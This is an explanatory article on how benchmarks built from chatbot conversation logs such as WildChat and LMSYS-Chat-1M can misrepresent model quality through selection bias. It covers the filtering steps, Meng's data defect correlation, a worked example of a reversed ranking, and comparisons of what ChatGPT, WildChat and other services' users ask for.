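# Selection bias in AI benchmarks built from one provider's chat logs

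## How a benchmark is made from chat logs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and AI companies use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give every model the same tasks and rank the models by score. The model receives each task as a prompt, which is the text of a request, sometimes with earlier turns of a conversation or attached files. Since 2023, several benchmark builders have taken their prompts from chat logs, the stored records of conversations between users and a deployed AI model.

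The prompts in a chat log are real requests, but they come only from people who could reach a particular service, chose to use it and allowed someone to keep the record. If those people ask for different or harder things than other people do, a score on their prompts can be a misleading measure of how well a model would serve everybody else. This kind of error is called selection bias. The amount of bias in a benchmark depends on who is in the log and how the builders turn the log into a score.

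### From exam questions to real requests

Early tests of language models looked like school exams. MMLU, one of the best known, is a large collection of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. A benchmark has to be scorable, and questions with an answer key are easy to score. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this advantage, though it argues for a different approach.

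Few people use a chatbot to take an exam. In *WildBench*, a benchmark built from chat logs, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) object that multiple-choice tests miss the open-ended problems users bring. In their examples, one user wants the complete file structure for a text-based business simulation game, and another wants a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history. Neither request can be graded with an answer key. Exams can also mislead about the skill they test. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and point to AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's success there would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks.

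The gap is wider outside English. According to *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), most benchmarks in Brazilian Portuguese are academic exams or translations of English tasks, and none of them reflects what Brazilians ask a chatbot for. *Prosa* therefore uses chat logs, and it reports how many items remained after each step.

### The steps from log to score

The usual route has six stages: collect conversations, remove personal data, remove duplicates, filter, draw a sample, and grade the models' answers. Builders vary the order and often merge stages. Prosa started from a public log called WildChat, and its numbers fell like this:

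| Step | What stays in | Conversations left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting log | Conversations without toxic content | about 3.2 million |
| Basic filter | Portuguese, from Brazil, at most five turns, one per internet address, no sign of redacted personal data | 3,889 |
| Length | Between 50 and 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) | 2,537 |
| Deduplication | Conversations that do not closely resemble another | 2,097 |
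| Difficulty | Tasks that at least one of two language models rates medium or harder | 1,420 |
| Topic | Tasks that fit a named topic | 1,399 |
| Clarity | Tasks with a clear request that a grader can assess | 1,355 |
| Random sample | A random draw from the remainder | 1,000 |

Most of the fall is intentional, since conversations in Russian don't belong in a benchmark for Brazil. Other steps change the mix of conversations less obviously. WildChat's curators mask personal details where their software detects them, and Prosa then drops any conversation that contains such a mask. This step presumably removes a larger share of requests from people who paste in letters or job applications than from people who ask about algebra. To find near-duplicates, a model turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The builders then remove near-duplicates, which are conversations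 whose lists point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.90 or more, where 1 is identical). As a result, a request that thousands of people make may count about as much as a request one person made once.

The difficulty filter removed about a third of the conversations that reached it. Malaquias Junior and colleagues describe the final random draw as preserving the natural distribution of topics and lengths. It does preserve the distribution among the 1,355 conversations left after filtering, but it cannot establish whether those conversations resemble all the Portuguese conversations in the log.

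Then comes grading. With no answer key, the builders use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. For each conversation in Prosa, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote a checklist of pass-or-fail criteria after seeing answers from three strong models. The judge replies yes or no to each criterion, and a model's score is

score = 100 × (criteria passed across all conversations) / (criteria across all conversations).

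Because the formula pools the criteria, a conversation with a long checklist counts more than one with a short checklist. The builders also selected among the criteria, discarding 34.9% of the 12,920, including those that all 16 tested models passed and those that all 16 failed. This widened the average gap between neighbouring models in the ranking from 2.22 to 3.26 points, even though the models and their answers were the same.

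Three judges from different companies agreed on all 16 ranks under this method. When the same judges gave each answer a single mark out of ten, the pair that differed most agreed on only seven ranks. The agreement on all 16 ranks is good evidence that the marking is consistent, but it doesn't show whether the prompts are typical, because judges could agree perfectly about prompts that hardly anyone would send.

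A benchmark can also be made from chat logs in only a few steps. K-Bench, from August 2026, tests models on requests that scientists sent to K-Dense Web, a commercial research assistant. Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 sessions uniformly at random from about 18,000 and used the first message of each, word for word and with its attachments. They applied no difficulty filter. They kept 178 sessions and dropped the 22 that did not run to completion on at least one of the nine models tested. They note that several models decline some requests on safety grounds, so even this lightly filtered sample underrepresents the kinds of request that at least one model refuses.

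### Two public logs

K-Dense could sample its own traffic, but most researchers have none. Running a chatbot is expensive, and the companies that run popular ones tend to keep their logs private for competitive reasons, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) complained in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* when they released a log of their own. Two public collections have therefore supplied the data for a large share of log-based benchmarks, including WildBench and Arena-Hard.

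A project at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, created WildChat. It put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations of AI software. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, both through the API, a paid service that lets outside programs send requests to the company's models. Visitors could chat for free and without an account in return for agreeing to let the project record their chats. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reproduces the clearest of the consent notices: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." The original release of WildChat holds about 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

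A later release is several times larger and runs to 31 July 2025. Most accounts still give April 2023 as its start, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) gives 9 March. Papers were already using the release by September 2025. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) counts 4,743,336 conversations in the full version. The version most people download omits 1.54 million toxic conversations, leaving about 3.2 million. Prosa started from this version.

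Many of the 3.2 million conversations in WildChat are repetitive. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that removing exact duplicates left 2.87 million, of which some 759,000 were already in the original release. About 1.02 million of the remaining conversations were in English, and a filter for repeated seven-word sequences left 247,830 of them. The likely reason is that, as Hicke and Tomlinson found, daily counts jump late in the collection period, largely because of prompts with identical templates for tasks such as translation or picking out names in a text. Someone had apparently connected a program to the free chatbot. Hicke and Tomlinson ended their own analysis at September 2024 to avoid most of these prompts. Benchmarks built from WildChat can therefore contain quite different material depending on which release they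 use and how it was cleaned.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, the other collection, holds 1 million conversations from April to August 2023. They came from about 210,000 internet addresses, through one website that a group of mostly academic researchers ran. The site was also free and needed no registration. Visitors consented by accepting its terms of use, a less conspicuous form of agreement than WildChat's pop-up. They could talk to one model, compare two anonymous models in the site's Chatbot Arena, or choose two models to compare side by side. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations with personal information but kept unsafe conversations, duplicates and low-quality chats so that the log would reflect what people typed.

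### One model, one provider, one point of access

Discussions of log-based benchmarks often refer to "one chatbot's users" without distinguishing three things: the model that answered, the provider (the company whose model it was) and the point of access (the site or app where people typed).

WildChat covers several models from one provider, OpenAI. In the later release, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini account for 90% of the conversations. But its users were people who came across a free page on a site for developers, not ChatGPT's customers, and the Allen Institute for AI says that most of them work in or near the IT sector. The product also differed from ChatGPT. The Institute noticed that GPT-4 often identified itself as GPT-3 on the WildChat page but gave its version correctly on ChatGPT's own site, perhaps because OpenAI adds hidden instructions there. The Institute also suspects that anonymity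 led people into conversations they would avoid on a service that requires registration. Papers that describe WildChat as a record of "ChatGPT use" omit these differences.

LMSYS-Chat-1M is the reverse case, with 25 models from many providers on one website. Vicuna-13B, an open model that the site offered by default, answered almost half of the million conversations (490,712), while GPT-4 answered 7,304 and Anthropic's Claude 2 answered 2,241. Having many providers did not bring in many kinds of user, because everyone came through the same website. By the dataset creators' own account, most users were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models.

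The model in the original chats can influence a benchmark's prompts, even though the benchmark discards that model's answers and asks new models to respond. Zheng and colleagues argue roughly that their prompts remain valuable because the original answers aren't used. This argument holds best for opening messages. In a longer conversation, the user's second message is a reaction to the original model's answer, and about half of Prosa's conversations have more than one turn. People also fit their requests to what a model can handle. Lin and colleagues attribute the long queries in WildBench to one of the models behind WildChat accepting very long inputs.

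### What a log is a sample of

Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* defines a survey's target population as the set of units one wants information about, and its frame as whatever list or device gives access to units. For a benchmark, the target population is the full set of prompts, or of people and their needs, that the score should describe. The sampling frame is the set of prompts the builders can draw from.

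Suppose a town council wants to know how far residents travel to buy food, and surveys people in the car park of a large supermarket outside town. The target population is every household, but the sampling frame is only the people who park there. Residents who walk to the corner shop have the shortest journeys and no chance of being asked, so the council's average comes out too high. This is selection bias, because the chance of entering the sample is related to the answer. A question about favourite colour might not have been biased by surveying the same people. Catalog of Bias' *Selection bias* entry, written for health research, likewise describes a systematic difference between the people in the study and the population of interest, and a systematic error that results from it.

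Prompts from an unusual set of users make a benchmark's result wrong only if models score better or worse on those prompts, or if the gap between models changes. The choice of prompts can have this effect. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate logged prompts from 1 to 10 on how useful they were for testing models, then compared 50 prompts rated above 8 with 50 rated below 2. In users' votes, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on 52% of the high-rated prompts and 22% of the low-rated ones.

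The council's survey would have been fine if the supermarket had commissioned it to learn about its own customers. Logs are likewise a good source for learning about the users who produced them. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that built a test for its internal AI platform and matched it to the platform's traffic by subject, number of available software tools, stage of the dialogue and number of steps. The company wanted to know how models would perform for its own teams, so its own log was the right sampling frame. Curation still removed roughly 28% of the sampled examples, either because annotators could not agree on acceptable answers or because the answer was free text that the scoring program could not check.

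Problems arise when a benchmark's results are applied to a wider population than the one its logs were sampled from. The coding company Cursor takes the tasks for its internal benchmark from its own engineers' sessions, and Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, presents the results as aligned with what developers in general do. That may well hold for some kinds of work, but the tasks come from only one company's staff. *UXBench* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 interactions with one Chinese assistant and argues that the sample closely resembles real-world use because it is random. However, the logs come from users who volunteered for an opt-in programme, so the sample represents those volunteers. It may also represent the assistant's other users if they ask for similar things, but extending the results to people who use a different assistant or none requires stronger assumptions.

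People who gave up on chatbots or never tried them matter if a benchmark is supposed to show how well AI meets the public's needs. Someone who tried a chatbot once and found it useless for their problem leaves at most one short conversation in the logs, and someone who never tried one leaves nothing, however much they might have to ask. WildChat grew more than fourfold between its two releases, which reduces the random error in estimates of what visitors to its chatbot pages wanted, but collecting for longer at the same point of access still leaves out people who never visit.

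## How selected prompts distort a score in theory

The usual error bar on a benchmark score covers only random error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set of possible questions. The standard error of the average score (roughly, how far it tends to land from the true average) is then the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error. The assumption of a random draw fails for chat logs, because some requests are much more likely to enter the benchmark than others.

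### Four conditions for getting in

A prompt reaches a benchmark only if someone with the need uses the service, brings this particular task to it, and has the chat recorded and released, and the builder then keeps the prompt. Let S be 1 for a prompt in the target population that ends up in the benchmark, and 0 for one that doesn't. Then

P(S=1) = P(uses the service) × P(brings the task) × P(chat is released) × P(builder keeps it)

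where each probability applies to prompts that got past the step before.

Price, location, language and age all affect who uses a service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* warns that people who connect from an unlisted country may lose their accounts, and its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* says that a payment method from such a country also leads to blocking. Models work better in some languages than in others (*Trust No Bot*, 2024), so speakers of a poorly served language have less reason to sign up. A free, anonymous page like WildChat's may skew the other way. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that its visitors could include people on low incomes and people in countries where ChatGPT is banned. WildChat's page also drew visitors from particular online communities, because people shared the link on several Reddit forums, according to *WildChat*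 (2024).

Even regular users skip tasks they doubt a chatbot can do, and they adjust their requests as they learn its strengths. A site can also attract prompts that people would rarely send elsewhere. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. They found 205 versions of the question of how many r's are in "strawberry", which people use to expose models' mistakes, and more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting.

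When a prompt is missing from a chat log, it is hard to tell whether the person who would have written it never used the service or used it but not for that task. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) make this point about social media in *TED-On*, which adapts the error categories of survey research to online records. If a platform's design discourages people so much that they leave no relevant trace, researchers cannot tell them apart from people who aren't on the platform.

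Users' privacy choices and company policy determine which chats can be used. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts from OpenAI's own systems. It excluded users who had opted out of model training, users who gave an age under 18, people who were not logged in, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts. It also did not cover business and education plans. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a later series on personal accounts, also omits company accounts and the coding product Codex, and OpenAI warns that the series probably underrepresents business and technical work as a result.

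The builder's filters, such as Prosa's difficulty filter, come last. Removing duplicates can also matter a lot. Hicke and Tomlinson count repeated templates as 39% of the conversations in the later WildChat release, with the ten most common templates alone making up over 15%.

Because the four probabilities multiply, modest differences at each step can produce a large one at the end. Here are some invented figures for two kinds of prompt:

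| Step | Coding prompt | Everyday advice prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person uses the service | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Person brings this task to it | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Chat is recorded and released | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Builder keeps the prompt | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |
| All four | 0.06 | 0.01 | 6 |

The selection steps together make a coding prompt six times as likely as a non-coding prompt to enter the benchmark, although no single step makes it more than twice as likely to be selected.

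### From unequal chances to a wrong score

Let Y be the score a model would get on a prompt. The quantity of interest is E[Y], the average over the whole target population. The benchmark estimates E[Y | S=1], the average over the prompts that got in. Since S is 0 for every excluded prompt, multiplying by S removes those prompts from the sum:

E[Y | S=1] = E[SY] / P(S=1)

Subtracting E[Y] from both sides gives the bias:

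E[Y | S=1] − E[Y] = (E[SY] − P(S=1) × E[Y]) / P(S=1) = Cov(S,Y) / P(S=1)

The covariance Cov(S,Y) is positive if prompts with high scores are more likely to be included and negative if they are less likely. If inclusion and score are uncorrelated, it is zero and the benchmark is right on average, even if its prompts look unusual. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng applies the same identity to incomplete records of any kind and stresses that it is plain algebra, which holds however the records were selected. It requires the recorded values to be correct, so any mistakes by an LLM judge are an additional source of error.

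User ratings are an extreme case, because the quality of an answer directly affects whether anyone rates it. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% from the raw feedback and 83% after correction. If each answer was either good or bad, users must have been more than nine times as likely to leave feedback on a bad answer as on a good one. Log-based benchmarks discard the original answers, so their selection is usually less direct and works through the topic, language or difficulty of the prompt.

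Most readers of a benchmark want to know which of two models is better. For that question, replace Y with D, model A's score on a prompt minus model B's:

bias in the measured gap = Cov(S,D) / P(S=1)

The measured gap is therefore wrong only if inclusion is correlated with D. A filter that keeps hard prompts and lowers both models' scores by ten points makes both scores too low but leaves the gap unchanged. Miller recommends analysing D question by question because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so subtracting one score from the other also cancels much of the random error.

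A leaderboard needs more than one such check, because every pair of models has its own D. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), which extends Miller's approach beyond two models, counts K(K−1)/2 pairs among K models. The 16 models in Prosa therefore form 120 pairs. A skewed set of prompts could be badly unfair to a few of those pairs even if it is fair to most of them.

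### A ranking that reverses

Suppose 20% of the target population's prompts are about coding and 80% ask for everyday advice. With the inclusion chances in the table above, the benchmark ends up with 60% coding and 40% advice. Model A is the better coder and model B gives better advice:

| | Model A | Model B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on coding | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Score on advice | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
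| Benchmark (60% coding, 40% advice) | 0.78 | 0.72 | +0.06 |
| Population (20% coding, 80% advice) | 0.66 | 0.74 | −0.08 |

A leads by 6 points on the benchmark, but B leads by 8 points in the population. The formula gives the same result. The benchmark includes 2% of all prompts (0.2 × 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.01), and the covariance between S and D is 0.0028. Dividing 0.0028 by 0.02 gives 0.14, the difference between −0.08 in the population and +0.06 on the benchmark.

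The models tie when coding makes up three-sevenths of the prompts, or about 43%. Coding reaches that share if coding prompts are only three times as likely to be selected as advice prompts. If the builder in this example had dropped the filter that favoured coding two to one, the models would have tied on the benchmark.

The calculation assumes that each model's score within a topic is the same in the benchmark as in the population. This could easily fail, because people who find a chatbot on a site for developers may ask for different kinds of advice than other people do, and a difficulty filter changes which prompts remain within each topic as well as the balance between topics. Suppose model A scores 0.60 on the logged advice prompts but would score 0.70 on the population's. Its true average is then 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.74, the same as B's. Counting advice prompts more heavily would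 correct the mix but still show B ahead by 8 points. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) treats covariate shift (a changed mix) and selection bias as separate threats to applying AI evaluations elsewhere, and proposes an estimator that handles both.

The numbers in this example are invented, but real sets of prompts also differ in how much programming they contain. Programming accounts for about 30% of the LMArena prompts that Jung and colleagues studied, while Chatterji and colleagues counted it as 4.2% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans, though the two teams sorted prompts differently.

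The gap between models also varies by topic. Jung and colleagues ranked models in each of 53 categories and compared each ranking with the overall one, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and for servers and storage, but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics. Some of this variation must be noise, since narrow categories contain few votes, but luck doesn't explain MiniMax-M1's 138 wins and 30 losses in mathematics. A more serious concern is that the rankings rely on users' votes, and users picked the correct response as the winner only 74% of the time on mathematical questions with a definite answer. Part of the variation may therefore reflect users'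 taste in explanations.

In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a system to predict a separate ranking of models for each prompt, then used it to send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted rank. This router took first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025. The result is evidence that different models are best on different prompts, because a router could at most have equalled a model that was best on every prompt.

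*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) measured how far weighting prompts differently could move a ranking. The researchers point out that a plain average already assumes that the prompts represent some population of interest. When they changed the weights in four established benchmarks, scores moved by up to 10% and models moved by up to five places out of 14. Their weights came from statistical groupings and random draws, so these figures indicate how fragile a ranking can be but don't measure the bias in any actual log.

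### Why more logs do not remove the bias

A bigger log is just as biased if every prompt's chance of inclusion grows by the same factor. If the chatbot in the example stays online for longer and those chances double, Cov(S,D) and P(S=1) both double, so the bias, which is their ratio, is still 0.14.

Adding logged prompts narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias. If the gap between the models varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.06 ± 0.03 with 1,000 prompts and 0.06 ± 0.003 with 100,000. Both intervals exclude the true gap of −0.08. A random sample of just 13 prompts would have a standard error of 0.14, the same size as the bias.

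Meng's analysis explains why large samples fail in this way. He rewrites the covariance formula as a product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity being averaged, f is the fraction of the population in the data, and ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between a unit's value and its being recorded. In a simple random sample from a population of size N, ρ is typically around 1/√N. If people select themselves, ρ need not be that small. The error, measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, is ρ × √(N − 1), so for a given ρ it grows with the population. The error vanishes when f reaches 1, but getting close to that means recording nearly the whole population. With ρ at 0.05, data on half of a large population give an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of 400 would.

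Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He roughly estimated that all the late polls together reached about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. From a large election survey, he estimated ρ at about −0.005 for reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, 2.3 million responses are only as informative as about 400 random ones, so the margin of error is about 5 percentage points instead of 0.06. In an evenly split electorate, 47.5% of respondents would be Trump supporters, an error of 2.5 points. More responses of the same kind would shrink the calculated margin of error but not this error.

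Vaccination surveys in 2021 allowed a direct test because US health authorities were counting doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count. By mid-May, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round overestimated it by 14. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by 4.2 points. At one stage the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same pattern in India, where the larger survey was off by 37 points on average and a designed survey about a tenth of its size was off by 14.

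*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Meng, objects that his framework leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias and can't determine whether a survey suits other purposes, such as tracking a trend. The second objection partly applies to benchmarks, since a developer may only want to know whether a new version of a model beats the old one. But two versions of a model have their own D, like any other pair. An update that improves only coding will look three times as valuable on a benchmark with 60% coding prompts as it would in a population with 20%.

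A builder also cannot estimate ρ without data from outside the log. Every prompt in the log has S = 1, as Meng observes of survey respondents, so the log contains no direct information about how included prompts differ from excluded ones.

### When the bias is harmless

If the target population is the service's own users, the people who stay away don't matter, as with the supermarket that surveys its own customers. Opt-outs and filters still matter. In the invented example, about 43% of the prompts users bring to the service concern coding, the share at which the two models tie. A still leads by 6 points on the benchmark, entirely because of the builder's filter.

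Selection also doesn't distort a comparison between two models if the gap between them is the same on every topic, again provided that, within each topic, each model scores the same on the selected prompts as on all prompts. If A beats B by 5 points on both coding and advice, it wins by 5 under any mix of the two, although both models' scores may be too high or too low.

A weaker condition is enough to protect the ranking. A skewed mix of topics can reverse the order of two models only if each is better on at least one topic. Suppose A leads by 20 points on coding and by 2 on advice. Its lead would be nearly 13 points on the benchmark and fewer than 6 in the population, but A comes first either way.

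## Who the logged users are and what they ask

WildChat and LMSYS users asked for a different mix of things than ChatGPT's ordinary customers did, but it is harder to say how much of the difference comes from the users themselves. Researchers usually measure the mix by having a language model sort messages into categories and then reporting the share in each. Two such studies can disagree because they observed different users, but also because they covered different years or products, or defined categories such as "work" or "health" differently.

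### Visitors to the two public sites

Zheng and colleagues kept people coming to their site by regularly publishing new leaderboards, which helps to explain why most of the users behind LMSYS-Chat-1M were hobbyists and researchers. The team took 100,000 English conversations, dropped prompts under 32 or over 1,536 characters, and used software to group the rest into 20 clusters by meaning. They judged that most questions were about coding and software, which filled five clusters. Unsafe material filled another three. Two clusters contained many prompts with the same template, and the team suspects these prompts came from scripts.

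They warn that these topics might not match real-world use. The clusters may not match the whole log either, because the length limits remove very short questions and long pasted documents. The English-only sample also leaves out speakers of Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish, the next most common languages on the site.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), whose paper is also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, argue that both public logs lean towards technical users because people had to choose a non-standard interface to appear in them. A log can also lean towards heavy users. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed 211,414 sessions from the original WildChat release that open with a request. They defined core users as people with at least ten sessions spread over at least 15 days. These 2,032 users supplied 28% of the sessions, while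 people with three sessions or fewer supplied about 34%.

A couple of thousand regular users account for a large part of WildChat without dominating it. Heavy users have more influence on any log that counts conversations instead of people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected full ChatGPT histories from 1,252 users and found a median of 60 conversations per user but an average of 162, so a random draw of conversations from ordinary ChatGPT accounts would also favour the heaviest users.

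### What ChatGPT's customers ask

Chatterji and colleagues sampled messages from May 2024 to mid-2025. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of their study, 28.3% of messages sought practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness), 28.1% involved writing and 21.3% sought information. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. The researchers also classified 49% of messages as Asking (seeking information or advice), 40% as Doing (wanting the chatbot to produce something, such as an email or a program) and 11% as Expressing (neither).

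The mix of ChatGPT users changed quickly. In the first few months after launch, about 80% of active users whose first names indicated a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025, 48% did. Adults under 26 sent nearly half of all adult messages. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

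OpenAI's Signals series now follows consumer accounts month by month, using a sample of 1 million messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 of its data files:

| Share of consumer messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
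| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From users with typically feminine names* | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

*Among users whose first names are typically masculine or feminine.

The 4.6% covers mathematics and data analysis as well as programming, though headlines sometimes call it "coding". Some of the fall may be due to programmers moving to other tools, including Codex, which Signals excludes. When the data were collected explains only part of the contrast with the sites for enthusiasts, because even in July 2024 the three technical subjects together had less than half the 30% share that Jung and colleagues found for programming alone on LMArena.

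Because of these shifts, even an unbiased log can go out of date. In a random sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024, the share asking for technical help would be about three times what it was across the service in September 2026. The shifts came mainly from existing users changing what they used the chatbot for. Chatterji and colleagues found that the falling share of work messages came mostly from changes within each cohort of people who had joined at about the same time, rather than from the arrival of new users.

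Even OpenAI's own figures differ. Chatterji and colleagues put work at 47% of messages in June 2024 and 27% a year later, while Signals puts it at 51.6% in July 2024. OpenAI notes that the earlier study picked conversations at random and took one message from each, whereas Signals picks messages at random. Longer conversations therefore count for more in Signals, and if people have longer exchanges about work than about other things, Signals will report a higher work share for the same usage. The rise from 27% in the earlier study for June 2025 to 32.2% in Signals for September 2026 therefore isn't enough to show that work use recovered.

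### OpenAI's categories applied to WildChat

Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, came close to holding the labels fixed while changing the users. They took the 37,845 conversations that the later WildChat release records as coming from Australia, sorted them with OpenAI's categories and classifier prompts, and compared the shares with worldwide figures from Signals:

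| | WildChat, Australia | ChatGPT, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Doing | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Asking | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Expressing | 11.3% | 18.1% |
| Writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Self-expression (chat, relationships, role play) | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Three-quarters of WildChat visitors asked the chatbot to make something, compared with two-fifths on ChatGPT, and they wanted practical guidance only half as often. Technical help made up 9.0% of their conversations, barely more than in Signals, which doesn't fit the idea that the log is full of programmers. The most common specific requests were for translation (9.1%), fiction (8.5%) and edits to a text the user supplied (8.1%).

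Some of the gap in work use may come from differences in labelling. OpenAI instructs its classifier to judge whether a message is likely to be part of "work/employment", with "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example. Ma and colleagues describe their work category as including academic activity, which would include a student's essay. They relied on earlier validation of the classifiers and did not check a sample of these labels by hand.

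The table also compares one country with the whole world. To test the effect of country, the team drew 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of four other places. Work made up 40.9% of the British sample, 51.0% of the American, 53.0% of the Canadian and 83.8% of the Chinese. All four groups used the same chatbot pages and had their messages labelled in the same way, yet the spread between countries is wider than the gap between Australia and Signals. On this one measure, the British visitors look much like ChatGPT's customers. A benchmark that draws WildChat prompts from all countries mixes very different groups, in proportions that depend on who happened to find the page.

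The log also changed over time. Self-expression made up less than 10% of the Australian conversations for most of 2023 and 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues suggest that people began to use chatbots for personal matters as they became more familiar with them, or that better models encouraged it. Automated traffic may also have contributed, since the later part of WildChat contains repeated templates. Greetings and small talk in the Australian sample averaged only 1.05 turns, so most of these conversations ended after one message, while people who wanted company would probably have stayed longer.

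The conversations labelled "Australian" may not be representative of Australian users. Persian accounts for 11.3% of them and Yoruba for 3.1%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to Australia's multilingual society, but people elsewhere connecting through an Australian server would produce the same pattern, as would one or two very active users. Only 1,288 of the 37,845 conversations mention anything specifically Australian.

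### Claude, Perplexity and shared links

ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, differ most clearly in programming. Chatterji and colleagues contrast programming's 4.2% share of ChatGPT messages with its 33% share of work-related Claude conversations, a figure from a 2025 Anthropic study. The first percentage is based on all messages, the second only on conversations that might involve a job. Signals allows a fairer comparison. In its figures, as reproduced by Ma and colleagues, programming, mathematics and data analysis together make up 13.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages. On that basis, Claude's share is roughly two and a half times ChatGPT's instead of eight times. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the original gap partly to the different bases and partly to Claude having a different kind of user. This seems right, though the data can't separate the two effects.

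*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared five chatbot services. The researchers searched the Internet Archive for the web addresses of conversations that users had published, and downloaded 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. They used a small language model to sort the users' messages into OpenAI-style categories. Seeking information made up 63.3% of messages on Perplexity, which is built around web search, 42.8% on xAI's Grok, 38.3% on Google's Gemini and 34.2% on ChatGPT. Claude had the largest share of technical help, at 17.0%, but that figure comes from only 946 conversations.

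Yan and colleagues conclude that people match their requests to each platform's perceived strengths. That may be so, but the same figures would appear if each platform attracted different people who made the same kinds of requests wherever they went. Researchers would have to follow the same people across several services to tell these explanations apart.

Shared conversations are also unusual because users thought they were worth showing to someone. Writing makes up about a tenth of the shared ChatGPT messages, compared with 28.1% in Chatterji and colleagues' study, while seeking information makes up 34.2%, compared with 21.3%. This is plausible, since people have more reason to publish an interesting answer than a reworded email. Labelling could explain some of the difference, however. The classifier agreed with human labels on 82% of 100 test messages and put 19.0% of messages across the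 five platforms into "other" or "unknown". The shared ChatGPT conversations are also long, averaging 5.3 turns.

### Histories that users hand over

Data donation avoids the odd interface and the public audience. Users export their chat history from the ordinary product and give it to researchers, who can also ask them their age and gender instead of guessing from a first name. The weakness is that the data comes only from people who agree to donate it, often for money.

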